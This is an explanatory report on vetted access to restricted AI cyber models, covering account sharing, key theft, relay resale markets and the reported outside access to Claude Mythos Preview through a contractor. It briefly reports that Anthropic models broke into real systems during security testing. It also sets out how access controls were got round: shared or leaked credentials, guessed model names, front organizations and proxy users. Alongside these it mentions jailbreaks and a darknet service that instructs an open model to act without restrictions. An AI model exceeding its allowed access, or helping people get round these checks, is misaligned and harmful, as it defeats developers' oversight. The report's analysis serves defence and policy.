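# Account sharing, resale and proxy use of vetted AI access

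## What vetted access is and how it passes to other people

Vetted access is permission, granted by a developer after checking the user, to use a restricted AI model or one with some of its misuse safeguards loosened. Developers usually call it trusted access. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programs for people who defend computer systems, and Anthropic has another for the life sciences. The check justifies the looser treatment, so it matters whether the person the developer checked is the one who uses the model. But a colleague can borrow a login, and a company can apply on behalf of someone it does not name. Here, *transfer* means any passing of vetted access to someone the developer has not approved, whether by sharing, sale, theft or acting on that person's behalf.

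### Why developers loosen safeguards for some users

Security work is dual use. To find out whether a flaw matters, a defender has to do much of what an attacker would do with it, and a request for help can look the same from either of them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's generally available models block most cyber work.

The blocking also affects defenders, many of whom were running into high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, retells the case of an engineer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for simple security holes in his own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work.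 He finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. This is one man's account, and he does not name the Claude model involved, but it illustrates the problem that the access programs are meant to reduce.

"Safeguards" here means both the filters that developers run around a model to screen requests and the training that makes the model itself refuse. A vetted access program can lift the filters and leave the trained refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often a model responds to advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with the filters off for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and opened to a narrower group, completed 95.0%.

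The risk from leaked vetted access therefore depends heavily on its level. On these figures, a stranger who obtained the lower level in August would have gained almost nothing for the most dangerous requests, though the model would have been freer with everyday security tasks. At the upper level, the model would have answered nearly everything. The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures whether the model responds, not whether the answer works. OpenAI concedes in the same announcement that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage", but argues that getting them to defenders is worth those risks.

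### The two programs in late 2026

OpenAI began its program in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), when GPT-5.3-Codex was its strongest model for cyber work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* records that by June, approved customers could use GPT-5.5 with adjusted safeguards, and a smaller group had a preview of a specialized model. The program is now called Daybreak and has a Blue and a Red tier. Its newest restricted model, announced on November 5 in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires further approval in addition to Red-tier approval. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that only a small number of customers will have it at first, because of concern that malicious users could use it to make attacks much more powerful.

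Anthropic's Project Glasswing let organizations that secure the most critical software use Claude Mythos, a restricted model, and its Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted security professionals. On October 6, Anthropic merged the two into a single program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
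| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organizations | Sorting and confirming reported flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations, with rare exceptions | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real |
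| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations only | Authorized penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits and offensive tools |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations only, after review in collaboration with the US government | Authorized high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

No tier removes every limit. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists activities that stay prohibited at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also leaves the biology safeguards unchanged, so a leaked cyber login does not relax them. Biologists who need those safeguards adjusted can apply to the separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions alongside the cyber program.

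### Accounts, keys, tokens and relays

An account is the developer's record of a customer, which may be one person or an organization with thousands of users. To use the account, someone needs a credential, which is anything that proves to the developer's system that a request comes from an approved account.

People who sign in through a website or an app use a password or a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on a device. The server then issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps them logged in between questions. A thief who copies the token can use the account without logging in until the token expires or the developer revokes it.

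Software uses an API key instead of a password. The key is a secret string sent with each request, and the developer uses it to identify which account to bill. SPIRL's *Tutorial*, from a vendor of identity software for machines, likens a fixed API key to a password because it works for anyone who has it until somebody revokes it. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes a replacement, in which a program proves its identity through, say, the company's cloud provider and gets a short-lived credential when it needs one. Defense Access will stop accepting fixed keys on December 15, 2026. This will shorten the time a stolen credential is useful, but it won't show Anthropic which person is behind the program.

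A relay service is a server that forwards customers' requests to a model through accounts the customers do not own. People in China call such a service a transfer station. The relay attaches its own key or logged-in session to each request and returns the model's answer to the customer. The developer sees the relay's account and network address, but nothing of the customer except the text of the request. Anthropic bans unauthorized reselling and proxying, and singles out services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. The ban covers every Claude account, ordinary or vetted.

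### What the developer approves

The developer's servers can check the credential attached to a request, but not who is using it. The developer infers that from an earlier check, usually of an organization and the one person who filled in the application form.

In September 2026, for example, Anthropic sent an approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), to an applicant at a company called Fintable, under the older, single-level version of its program. Anthropic approved an organization ID, which is a string of letters and digits. It lifts the default block on basic penetration testing and similar work for the accounts under that ID, and tells teams that use several organizations to apply for each one.

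The present program is similar but adds a step. An owner or administrator applies for the whole organization. Anthropic asks for the organization's legal name, address and registration number, along with a photo ID and possibly a live selfie from the applicant. After approval, the administrator decides who gets access by assigning it to a workspace (a compartment of the account with its own members) or to a role. The administrator can add people later without a new application. In the two higher tiers, additions are subject to a cap, and newcomers must belong to the team named in the application. On the Team plan, a subscription for groups, approval gives every user access at once, so the administrator doesn't need to assign it.

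OpenAI's arrangement is similar. It approves an organization's API account or ChatGPT workspace, and the owner then switches Daybreak on for particular users, groups or API projects. A user with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra inside a workspace that also has Red approval, and standard safeguards anywhere else. The contract terms in *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of OpenAI's application form, define the "Approved Access Credentials" as the organization's ID, its API keys and the specific user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The person who submits the form goes through an ID check, and the customer judges whether the other users have a valid need.

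An *approved user* is anyone cleared by the developer or by an approved organization acting under the developer's rules. In a large company, the developer may have checked one person's identity while dozens of people work under the approval. This arrangement is practical, because a bank's security team, for example, changes every month and AI companies don't want to interview each new hire. But it leaves a gap between the party that was checked and the person typing. The gap is narrowest for individual applicants, whose approval covers only themselves. Even then, the server receives only a login, which doesn't show who is typing.

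### Four ways across the gap

The examples below are invented. Most documented resale involves ordinary accounts, but keys and logins work the same way on vetted accounts.

Dana analyzes malware and has Defense Access as an individual. A friend at another firm is struggling to meet a deadline, so she gives him her password and reads him the confirmation code over the phone. The developer sees activity on Dana's account, which may be busier than usual or used from two cities on the same afternoon. Dana knows she has shared her access and probably thinks of it as a favor. If she had worked under her employer's approval instead, the employer would have signed the terms but known nothing about the sharing.

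Vetted access can pass to outsiders through a stolen or resold key. For example, an engineer at an approved testing firm publishes code that accidentally includes an API key. A stranger copies the key, connects it to a relay service and sells requests to whoever pays. The AI developer sees a valid key and the right organization ID, and it bills the firm. The traffic may show signs of the change, such as unfamiliar network addresses or a jump in volume, but the firm doesn't know until it checks its usage. If the engineer had sold the key, the firm still wouldn't know, although one of its employees would. A firm's suppliers may also hold working credentials, even though the developer vetted only the firm. Outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's restricted model, through a contractor.

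Vetted access can also pass to an outsider through a front organization. Suppose a small consultancy with a genuine registration, a website and two certified testers wins approval for offensive work. Its real owner is a company abroad that would have failed the check, and that company decides what the testers ask the model and receives the output. Nobody hands over a credential, and the developer sees the people it approved using the approved accounts and machines as they said they would. The managers know about the arrangement, though a junior tester might not. Developers do consider this risk when deciding whom to admit. The October 2026 text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists, among its grounds for turning an organization down, the risk that somebody diverts the capabilities, the risk that somebody compels access, and the question of whom the work is ultimately for.

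An approved researcher becomes a **proxy user** by, for example, accepting money from an acquaintance to ask the model questions and send back the answers. The researcher works from their usual location and laptop and passes every login check honestly. Only the content of the requests could look odd to the developer, and security researchers often make odd requests. The researcher knows that the work is for someone else, but may have heard a false story about who that is and why they want it.

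Stronger logins and shorter-lived keys can help against shared logins and stolen keys, where someone who wasn't approved gets the credential. They do very little about front organizations or proxy users, because the approved organization or person still holds the credential.

### Jailbreaks and permitted delegation

Transferring vetted access is different from jailbreaking, though people sometimes confuse the two. A jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have stopped. The jailbreaker may be using their own account with every safeguard on. For most purposes, someone who obtained vetted access by transfer doesn't need to defeat any safeguards, because the model is answering as its developer intended, but to the wrong person. Anthropic bans the two in separate clauses, and they need different fixes. Better training against trick prompts, for example,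 would not have stopped Dana's friend. The two can also be combined, since a person with a stolen key would still have to jailbreak the model to get help with something that no tier allows.

A transfer is harder to distinguish from delegation that the program permits, because security firms work for other people. Both programs cover only internal work by default, but each has a way for firms to serve clients. Anthropic's main one is the managed service, in which a firm's own staff use the model on code or systems that a customer owns or operates. The customer receives finished work, such as a findings report or repaired code, and according to Anthropic never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Each managed service needs its own approval. Anthropic has since begun to take applications, in the Defense tier, for products that customers use without being able to direct the model. It does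 not yet accept products that let customers direct the model. OpenAI sends firms with outside customers to a partner program, which builds OpenAI's cyber models into the partners' own products and services, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

Proxy use and a managed service may involve identical requests, since in both an approved tester asks a model about somebody else's software and passes on what was learned. In a managed service, however, the developer has agreed to the arrangement beforehand, the customer has a right to the systems under test, and a member of the firm's staff reviews the result before it goes out. None of this is visible in the request, so a developer looking at the traffic can tell delegation from transfer only if it knows what it agreed to, and with whom.

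## How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of a model that Anthropic restricted to vetted users. Anthropic had not approved any of them, and they got in with the help of a member who worked for one of its contractors. Almost everything known about the incident comes from one Bloomberg News article, which other outlets retold, and a short statement by Anthropic. The retellings differ on how the group got in, and which safeguard would have stopped them depends on those details.

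### The restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company named eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. All of them were to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source code. Anthropic did not plan a general release. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not finished the safeguards meant to block the model's most dangerous answers, so in April the main protection against misuse was the limit on who could use it.

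Anthropic's announcement dates the launch to April 7, the same day the group told Bloomberg it got in (Tech Brew, 2026), though some accounts, such as Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026), put the launch on April 10. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so anyone who got in on launch day only had to find a system that was already working. Outsiders could also have known that the model existed, because Fortune had revealed it earlier, after a security lapse exposed details in a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

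### How the group got in

The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to collect information about unreleased AI models. According to Gizmodo, the group ran bots that searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for traces of these models. VKTR, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group tried several strategies to reach Mythos Preview before one worked.

To use a model that isn't public, an outsider needs to know where to send requests and needs a credential that the server accepts. The member who worked for the contractor supplied the credential. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used that person's own login details. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) instead reports that the group exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging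 to vendors that had access for penetration testing. Hackread attributes this to Bloomberg's report, but the detail is missing from the longer retellings in Fortune, Euronews and The Next Web, so it is weakly sourced. If it is right, several people at a vendor were using one login, and the vendor may have had trouble working out whose access had leaked.

The group guessed the model's online location. Companies tend to name their models and web addresses in a pattern, so someone who knows the pattern from earlier models can try the obvious next name. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says the group made the guess because it was familiar with Anthropic's conventions. Shane Fry of the security company RunSafe Security, who was commenting on the news and had not investigated the case, described a simpler method. He told eSecurity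 Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name".

Quiroz-Gutierrez traces the group's knowledge of Anthropic's practices to a data breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies people to help train AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that hackers had compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and that a group called Lapsus$ used this to get into Mercor. The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Most of the concern was about job candidates' personal information, but Mercor also handled data for AI companies.

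Tom's Hardware gives the Mercor data too much weight when it concludes that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor". By every detailed account, the group also needed the contractor's access, and people who knew the address but had no credential should have got an error message. The stolen data may not have been necessary, if The Next Web is right that knowing Anthropic's other addresses was enough.

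The group had to guess where Mythos Preview was located, but a contractor whom Anthropic had assigned to test the model would have known. This suggests that the member's job did not involve the model and that the member's credential could open it anyway, which would mean the permissions were broader than the job required. This is an inference from press accounts, but it is consistent with all of them.

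### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic confirmed

Bloomberg published its article on April 21, two weeks after the launch. If Gizmodo and VKTR read the article correctly, its main source was the person who worked for the contractor. The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that somebody in the group had working access when the reporter saw it. They are much weaker evidence of when the access began, how many people used it, or what they asked for before the demonstration. On those points, the public has only the group's own account, and its members were breaking the rules.

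The group still had access when Bloomberg's article appeared, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Heise's *Anthropic's dangerous AI Mythos* relays a report that Anthropic had not noticed the access.

*Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* (Davies, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who told Euronews that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic did not confirm that anyone had got in. It said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems, or of activity beyond the vendor's environment. However, the main danger with a restricted model lies in its answers rather than in stolen files, and people inside the vendor's environment could get those answers without going any further.

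It is also unclear what kind of environment the group accessed. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites people familiar with the matter who linked the activity to an external development platform, separate from the service that Anthropic's customers use. Anthropic did not name the vendor. Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that the group also reached other unreleased models, but Hackread notes that nobody has confirmed this. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* lists the scope and duration of the access among the facts still missing in April.

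Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed since then who the vendor was, how long the access lasted, when it ended or what the company changed, and no public finding on these points has surfaced. When Anthropic updated its Project Glasswing announcement in October to say that members would move to the Specialized Access tier, it did not mention the incident. It was more open about a different failure. In July, it announced that several of its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and explained that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Without a comparable account of the April incident, people outside Anthropic cannot judge whether it has closed the route.

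### Why harmless use is little comfort

The source said the group used Mythos Preview regularly but avoided cybersecurity, asking instead for simple things such as websites. The members were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", the source told Bloomberg, as quoted by Gizmodo. No one has publicly linked the group to an attack, so the damage may well have been small.

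The access control failed to keep unapproved people out, so that outcome depended on the group's own choices. Tom's Hardware gives a less innocent reason for those choices, saying the members picked dull tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them and cut them off. A spy or a criminal would have the same reason to start quietly. A monitor that looks only for dangerous requests would have found nothing wrong with the group's traffic, and so would not have revealed that unapproved people were using the model.

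Other people have done harm with access that was not theirs. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys to run a hacking campaign against several victims. The Discord group's access is more worrying because those keys were probably ordinary ones, while the group had a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord group had got in, "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence of a Chinese breach, but his argument supports the weaker conclusion that a route open to hobbyists on the first day was also open to better-equipped people, and that Anthropic would have needed its own records to rule out their having used it.

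### Vendors and contractors as a point of failure

Lindner also thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. Wider access does make leaks more likely, but the outsiders reportedly got in through an Anthropic contractor, and having fewer partners would not have closed that route.

AI developers depend on contractors to test models for dangerous abilities, rate their answers and supply training data. Some of this work has to happen before release, when the developer most wants to keep the model private, so a contractor's staff may hold working credentials for systems that customers cannot access. The developer usually has a contract with the firm, but the firm chooses the staff and decides whether they share logins and how quickly former employees lose access. The Next Web describes the April incident as a failure in the gap between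 Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor that held credentials.

The software engineer Kian Kyars (2026) lists some other places where a restricted model can be exposed: evaluation dashboards, cloud deployments, customer allowlists and temporary experiments, along with "humans who are not quite sure which of these count as production". Anthropic, for example, planned to offer Mythos Preview to participants through its own API and three outside cloud services, in addition to whatever its contractors were using. Each route needs the same permission check, because an outsider will use whichever one lacks it.

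None of this is specific to AI. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, stresses that the group used ordinary, well-known techniques. In October, AI agents reportedly broke into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). That incident did not involve a transfer of vetted access, but the weak point was again outside the company.

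### Which measures would have stopped it

Removing unused access rights is the measure most likely to have worked. The server would keep a list of accounts allowed to use Mythos Preview and refuse all others, even those with a valid credential for other models. A contractor whose work did not involve the model would not be on the list, so guessing the address would not have given them access. Kyars compares this to a building where a visitor may know where the door is, as long as the wrong badge cannot open it.

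This would have failed if the vendor's staff shared one account and some of them were testing Mythos Preview, because the account would have needed the permission and everyone who used the account would have had it too. With individual accounts, the vendor can give the permission to the testers alone. Even then, a member whose own login could open the model could have let friends use it. Anthropic would have known whose login it was, though, which might have deterred the member.

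A server can have a list of permitted networks, such as those in the vendor's offices, and reject requests from anywhere else. Such a list would have stopped group members who sent requests from home with a copied key. But if they first connected to the vendor's platform and used the model from there, Anthropic would have seen the vendor's network address and accepted the request. This is a serious possibility because Anthropic said the activity took place in the vendor's environment. In that case, the vendor would have needed a similar restriction on its own platform.

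An alert would have notified Anthropic the first time an account called the restricted model. It could not have prevented the first session, but it could have cut two weeks of access to a day or less if somebody had read it and known who was supposed to be using the model. It would also have worked even if the requests looked routine. It would have been less useful on launch day, when newly admitted organizations were presumably making their first requests too. A company that already has an accurate list of expected users can block everyone else, so the alert is most useful as a backup in case the list is wrong.

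The group's failed attempts might have exposed it even earlier. Ram Varadarajan, the chief executive of Acalvio, which sells decoy products, recommended in Hackread that companies plant decoys inside their systems so that an intruder's movements set off alarms. This suits the case because a false model name that no legitimate user has reason to try would catch people who are guessing, though it would have missed a group that guessed correctly the first time.

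Several other common measures would probably have made little difference:

| Measure | Why it would have done little here |
|---|---|
| Checking the contractor's identity | Nobody has reported that the member used a false name |
| Phishing-resistant login | The member could log in properly and then let others use the model |
| Short-lived keys | Someone with a continuing right to access can keep getting new keys, though a copied key would soon have stopped working |
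| Filters for dangerous cyber requests | The group reportedly asked for websites |
| Names that are harder to guess | They might have delayed the group, until the next leak revealed them |

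## Assessing the market for resold AI access

The April leak of Claude Mythos Preview does not appear to have involved any money, but there is a large trade in access to ordinary AI models, which several investigators described in 2026. Vetted accounts use the same kinds of keys and logins as ordinary ones, so this trade shows which channels sellers of vetted access could already use, and how well those channels hold up when developers ban accounts.

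### Who supplies whom

Much of the demand comes from China, where Anthropic does not offer its models. Since September 2025, the company has also refused any business majority-owned by firms based there. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes relay services as a common way around these bans. The sellers don't hide much. In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

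Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, divides the market into four layers, and Qian describes it similarly. Merchants in the top layer register accounts in bulk or buy them from other people. They rely on other suppliers for phone numbers that receive sign-up codes and for payment cards that pass American or European billing checks.

The merchants sell to the operators of account pools, who combine dozens or hundreds of accounts, keep each one within its usage limits, and move traffic to another account when a developer blocks one. A pool may also include accounts for apps built on a model, since any account that returns the model's answers is usable.

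Relay services buy access from the pools and sell it to the public. A customer pays in yuan and receives a key issued by the relay, which deducts the cost of each request from the customer's balance. The buyers include students, professors, software developers and companies, as well as resellers who buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals. One operator often runs both the pool and the relay.

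Qian relied on informal conversations and desk research. Willison (2026) points out in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* that Lenhard's main source was a thread on a Chinese forum. Qian and Lenhard agree on how the market is structured, which is reassuring, though both may have heard the same talk. The evidence about profits is much weaker. Lenhard quotes a forum member's unchecked claim that big players earn hundreds of thousands a day by collecting Claude's answers to train other models.

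### Why banning one link does so little

If Anthropic bans fifty accounts in a pool, the pool moves their traffic to the remaining accounts, and its operator buys fifty more from a merchant. If a hosting company shuts down a relay instead, the pool still has its accounts, and customers can find another relay on a price-comparison site. Qian writes that most participants own only one or two links in the chain, and that suppliers can have a new relay running within hours of a ban.

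The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The servers were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so even the largest host could remove only a small part of the market.

Team Cymru counted servers rather than businesses, and one operator may run many servers. The increase to 80,000 may also reflect a longer search. But the scan could have missed many relays, because Team Cymru probably recognized them by their software and did not count those that used something else. All but 58 of the first 10,867 servers it found ran one of two programs by the same developer, while nearly every relay that Lenhard looked at ran one of two other programs.

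The software is not an easy target either. The most common program in the scan is open source, and people have copied it more than 8,000 times. Lenhard notes that companies also use such programs legitimately, to manage their own accounts and spending.

Bans have some effect. *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости, describes intermediaries who constantly have to look for replacements for blocked accounts. But a ban costs the seller little more than the price of a new account, though it also annoys some customers. As long as ordinary accounts are cheap to create, developers can ban many of them without putting sellers out of business.

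### What resold access costs

Developers charge software customers an official list price per token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. Qian reports that relays usually charge one yuan for usage that would cost a dollar at list price. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 used an exchange rate of 6.73 yuan to the dollar in late September (*黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%*, 2026). At that rate, relays usually charge about 15% of list price, which is within Qian's general range of 10 to 30%.

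Some offers are far cheaper. Lenhard found a package that gave the buyer $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan (about $63), or about 0.13 yuan (1.9 US cents) per dollar of usage. His article gives this as "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which uses the wrong currency and inverts the ratio. Taken literally, it would mean that the customer paid nearly eight times the list price. The true discount is about 98%, close to the 97.8% he gives for the cheapest relay in his ranking.

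The trade also exists outside China. Lenhard's follow-up, *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (2026), describes brokers who buy unused credits from startups and resell them. One offered him access to $100,000 of usage a day. He estimates very roughly that the sellers he looked at were offering tens of millions in credits. Okta, which sells login software, found more than half a dozen resellers advertising on underground forums and messaging services, and researchers at Google found discounted access for sale on the dark web.

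| Seller | Price as a share of list price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Typical relay in China | About 15% | Qian |
| Ten cheapest relays in a ranking of 49 | 2–6% | Lenhard |
| Cheapest dark-web offers found by Google | 3% | IT之家 |
| One reseller with English-language advertising | 5–15% | Okta |
| Brokers of unused startup credits | 20–70% | Lenhard |

These are advertised prices, and customers' actual savings may be smaller. Anthropic's flat-rate subscriptions cost heavy users far less per token than list price, so someone who could buy a subscription directly would save less by using a relay. Some relays also use more tokens than necessary. Developers charge little for text that the model has recently processed and stored, but that discount disappears when the relay moves a customer to another account. Qian says some relays may also inflate usage on purpose, and an outsider would struggle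 to tell whether the extra usage was deliberate.

### How sellers can afford the discounts

**Free credits** are the best-documented method. The reseller in the table explained on its website that it collects accounts with bonus credit and spreads its customers' requests across them. The credit came from Amazon's cloud service, which offered new customers $100 in July 2026 and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Okta thinks the reseller probably used fraudulent registrations to get the credit.

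The operators had left a status page public, and it showed 881 users, 872 of them active. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) rounds this to nearly 900 active users. Okta doesn't report how the site defined "active", and since almost every user counted, it may only mean that the account was still open. A second reseller, also with fewer than 1,000 users, said it relied on startup credits. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in such credits, and Anthropic up to $100,000.

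These businesses are small by the standards of the Chinese market. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracked drew a combined 3.6 million visits a month, according to his article as quoted in skybrian's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, though visits don't show how many customers the relays had.

Okta also has direct evidence of people registering accounts in bulk. Its logs for one company with an AI video service show more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses. Okta's technical post dates them from June 2023 to July 2026, while Kirk puts them within one month of 2026. The attempts happened either way, but the monthly rate differs by a factor of almost 40 depending on which dates are right.

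**Divided subscriptions** are a plausible source of resold access, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from them. A seller buys a subscription for $200 a month and splits it among several customers, each with an hourly limit. Qian takes this account from public discussions. Markovic's article adds some support, because the most common relay program can turn a subscription into access for other software and bill each user separately.

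Qian and Lenhard both mention stolen payment cards, which let an operator get an account for almost nothing. Lenhard also describes people who pay with their own card, use the service and then dispute the charge. Qian says it is difficult to verify how much of the supply depends on card fraud, and Lenhard gives no figure.

Credential theft is better documented than card fraud. Okta examined stolen data released on Telegram in August 2026, with logs from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for major technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. Kirk also describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage he had not authorized, and an organization that lost nearly $1 million. This evidence shows that sellers can get working credentials without registering an account, but not what share of the relays'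 supply is stolen.

**Customers' logs** may be a further source of income. The relay operator can read every question and answer that passes through, including a customer's private code. Several Chinese developers have said that operators offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. The likely buyers would be companies that want to train their own models on Claude's answers, which is known as distillation. Qian points to collections of Claude's answers on the public site Hugging Face, but these may not have come from relay logs. She treats the systematic sale of logs as unverified.

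Vedomosti estimates that grey-market buyers have brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion. If that is even roughly right, much of the resold access comes from paid accounts rather than free or stolen ones.

### Whether customers get the model they pay for

Sellers can also save money by **substituting a cheaper model**. Customers see only the answers, so they may not notice. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for this at CISPA, a German information security research center.

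The researchers started with papers from two AI conferences and searched the published code for addresses of unofficial services. They identified 17 services, which 187 research papers had used. They tested only three, chosen partly for popularity, although Qian writes that they audited all 17. From September to December 2025, they sent identical questions to eight models through each of the three services and through the official ones. They ran each test three times, covering 24 combinations of model and unofficial service.

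Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service and about 37.00% through the relays, one of the largest drops in the study. On mathematics and science tests, one of the relays scored an average of only 2.64 percentage points lower than the official service.

The paper does not support the common claim that its medical result proves relays swap models. The researchers also used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three relays. They suggest that the relays may have used the genuine model but reduced the reasoning it does before answering, which would save money. The three relays' rates of agreement with the official service on the medical questions were also nearly identical, between 49.57% and 49.65%. The relays may have shared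 a supplier or a setting, though the researchers could not establish the cause.

The other models provide better evidence of swapping. In total, 11 of the 24 combinations (46%) failed the fingerprint test. Test errors alone are unlikely to explain that many failures, because fingerprinting was right 96% of the time in a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering.

Some of the individual matches are still hard to believe. The models that two relays sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. Such a small model should have done much worse, so the relays may have used another model with a similar style.

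Price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost, but 24 combinations are too few to rule out a modest effect. The study included no Claude models, although Claude is central to the trade that Qian describes. It therefore shows that some relays misrepresent what they sell, but not how often a buyer of Claude in late 2026 gets something else.

### Whether anyone has sold vetted access

There is no confirmed public case of anyone selling a verified cyber account, a verified biology account or access to Mythos. The two resellers that Okta describes in detail offered general models such as Claude Opus and Sonnet. Press reports of the April leak don't mention a sale either.

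Several offers similar to resold access turned out to be scams or ordinary products. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on a study by the security company Positive Technologies and a center at ITMO University in Russia. The researchers found sellers charging $60 to $700 for AI that supposedly had no restrictions and specialized in cyberattacks. They examined leaked source code from one of these services, which had more than 4,000 registered users and about 200 paying ones. The service ran an open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to act like an AI without restrictions. Its advertised tools for scanning networks and generating viruses did not exist, and it mostly summarized public articles on security.

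Buyers of ordinary accounts get cheated too. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026) reports that Russians are overpaying for Claude accounts that may not work. Okta contacted a seller who asked $40 for a trial account with an AI video service and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership after the trial. A well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller, who had a history of cheating customers.

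The Mythos name also attracts fraud. *Anthropic Mythos Phishing Domains* (2026), by the security vendor BforeAI, counted 3,188 web domains with Claude or Mythos themes between April 1 and May 15, 2026. The company thinks most were short-lived or held in reserve for later attacks. These domains show that criminals expect people to look for Mythos, but not that any of the criminals can supply it.

An advertisement for "verified" access is weak evidence of a leak. Even a demonstration could mislead, because an open model with its refusals removed will also answer dangerous questions, though less well. Fingerprinting can suggest which model is answering, but not whether the developer has loosened the safeguards on that account. The developer is in the best position to check, because it can buy the access, send a distinctive request and see whether its own records show that request under an approved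 account.

The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. Investigators found the relay market because it advertises to thousands of customers. Someone selling vetted access would have good reason to deal privately with one or two buyers, since the developer could answer a public advertisement and trace the account. A vetted user who submits requests on someone else's behalf would not need to share a login.

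### What a vetted account might be worth

Ordinary access resells at a discount because most buyers want something cheaper than the official service. Vetted access might resell for more than its list price, because its most likely buyers would be people who could not pass the check. The size of that premium depends on what else they could use. For buyers who want help with advanced cyber requests, OpenAI's internal test suggests a large premium at the upper level of access and almost none at the lower one. Open models also limit the premium, since anyone can download them without a check.

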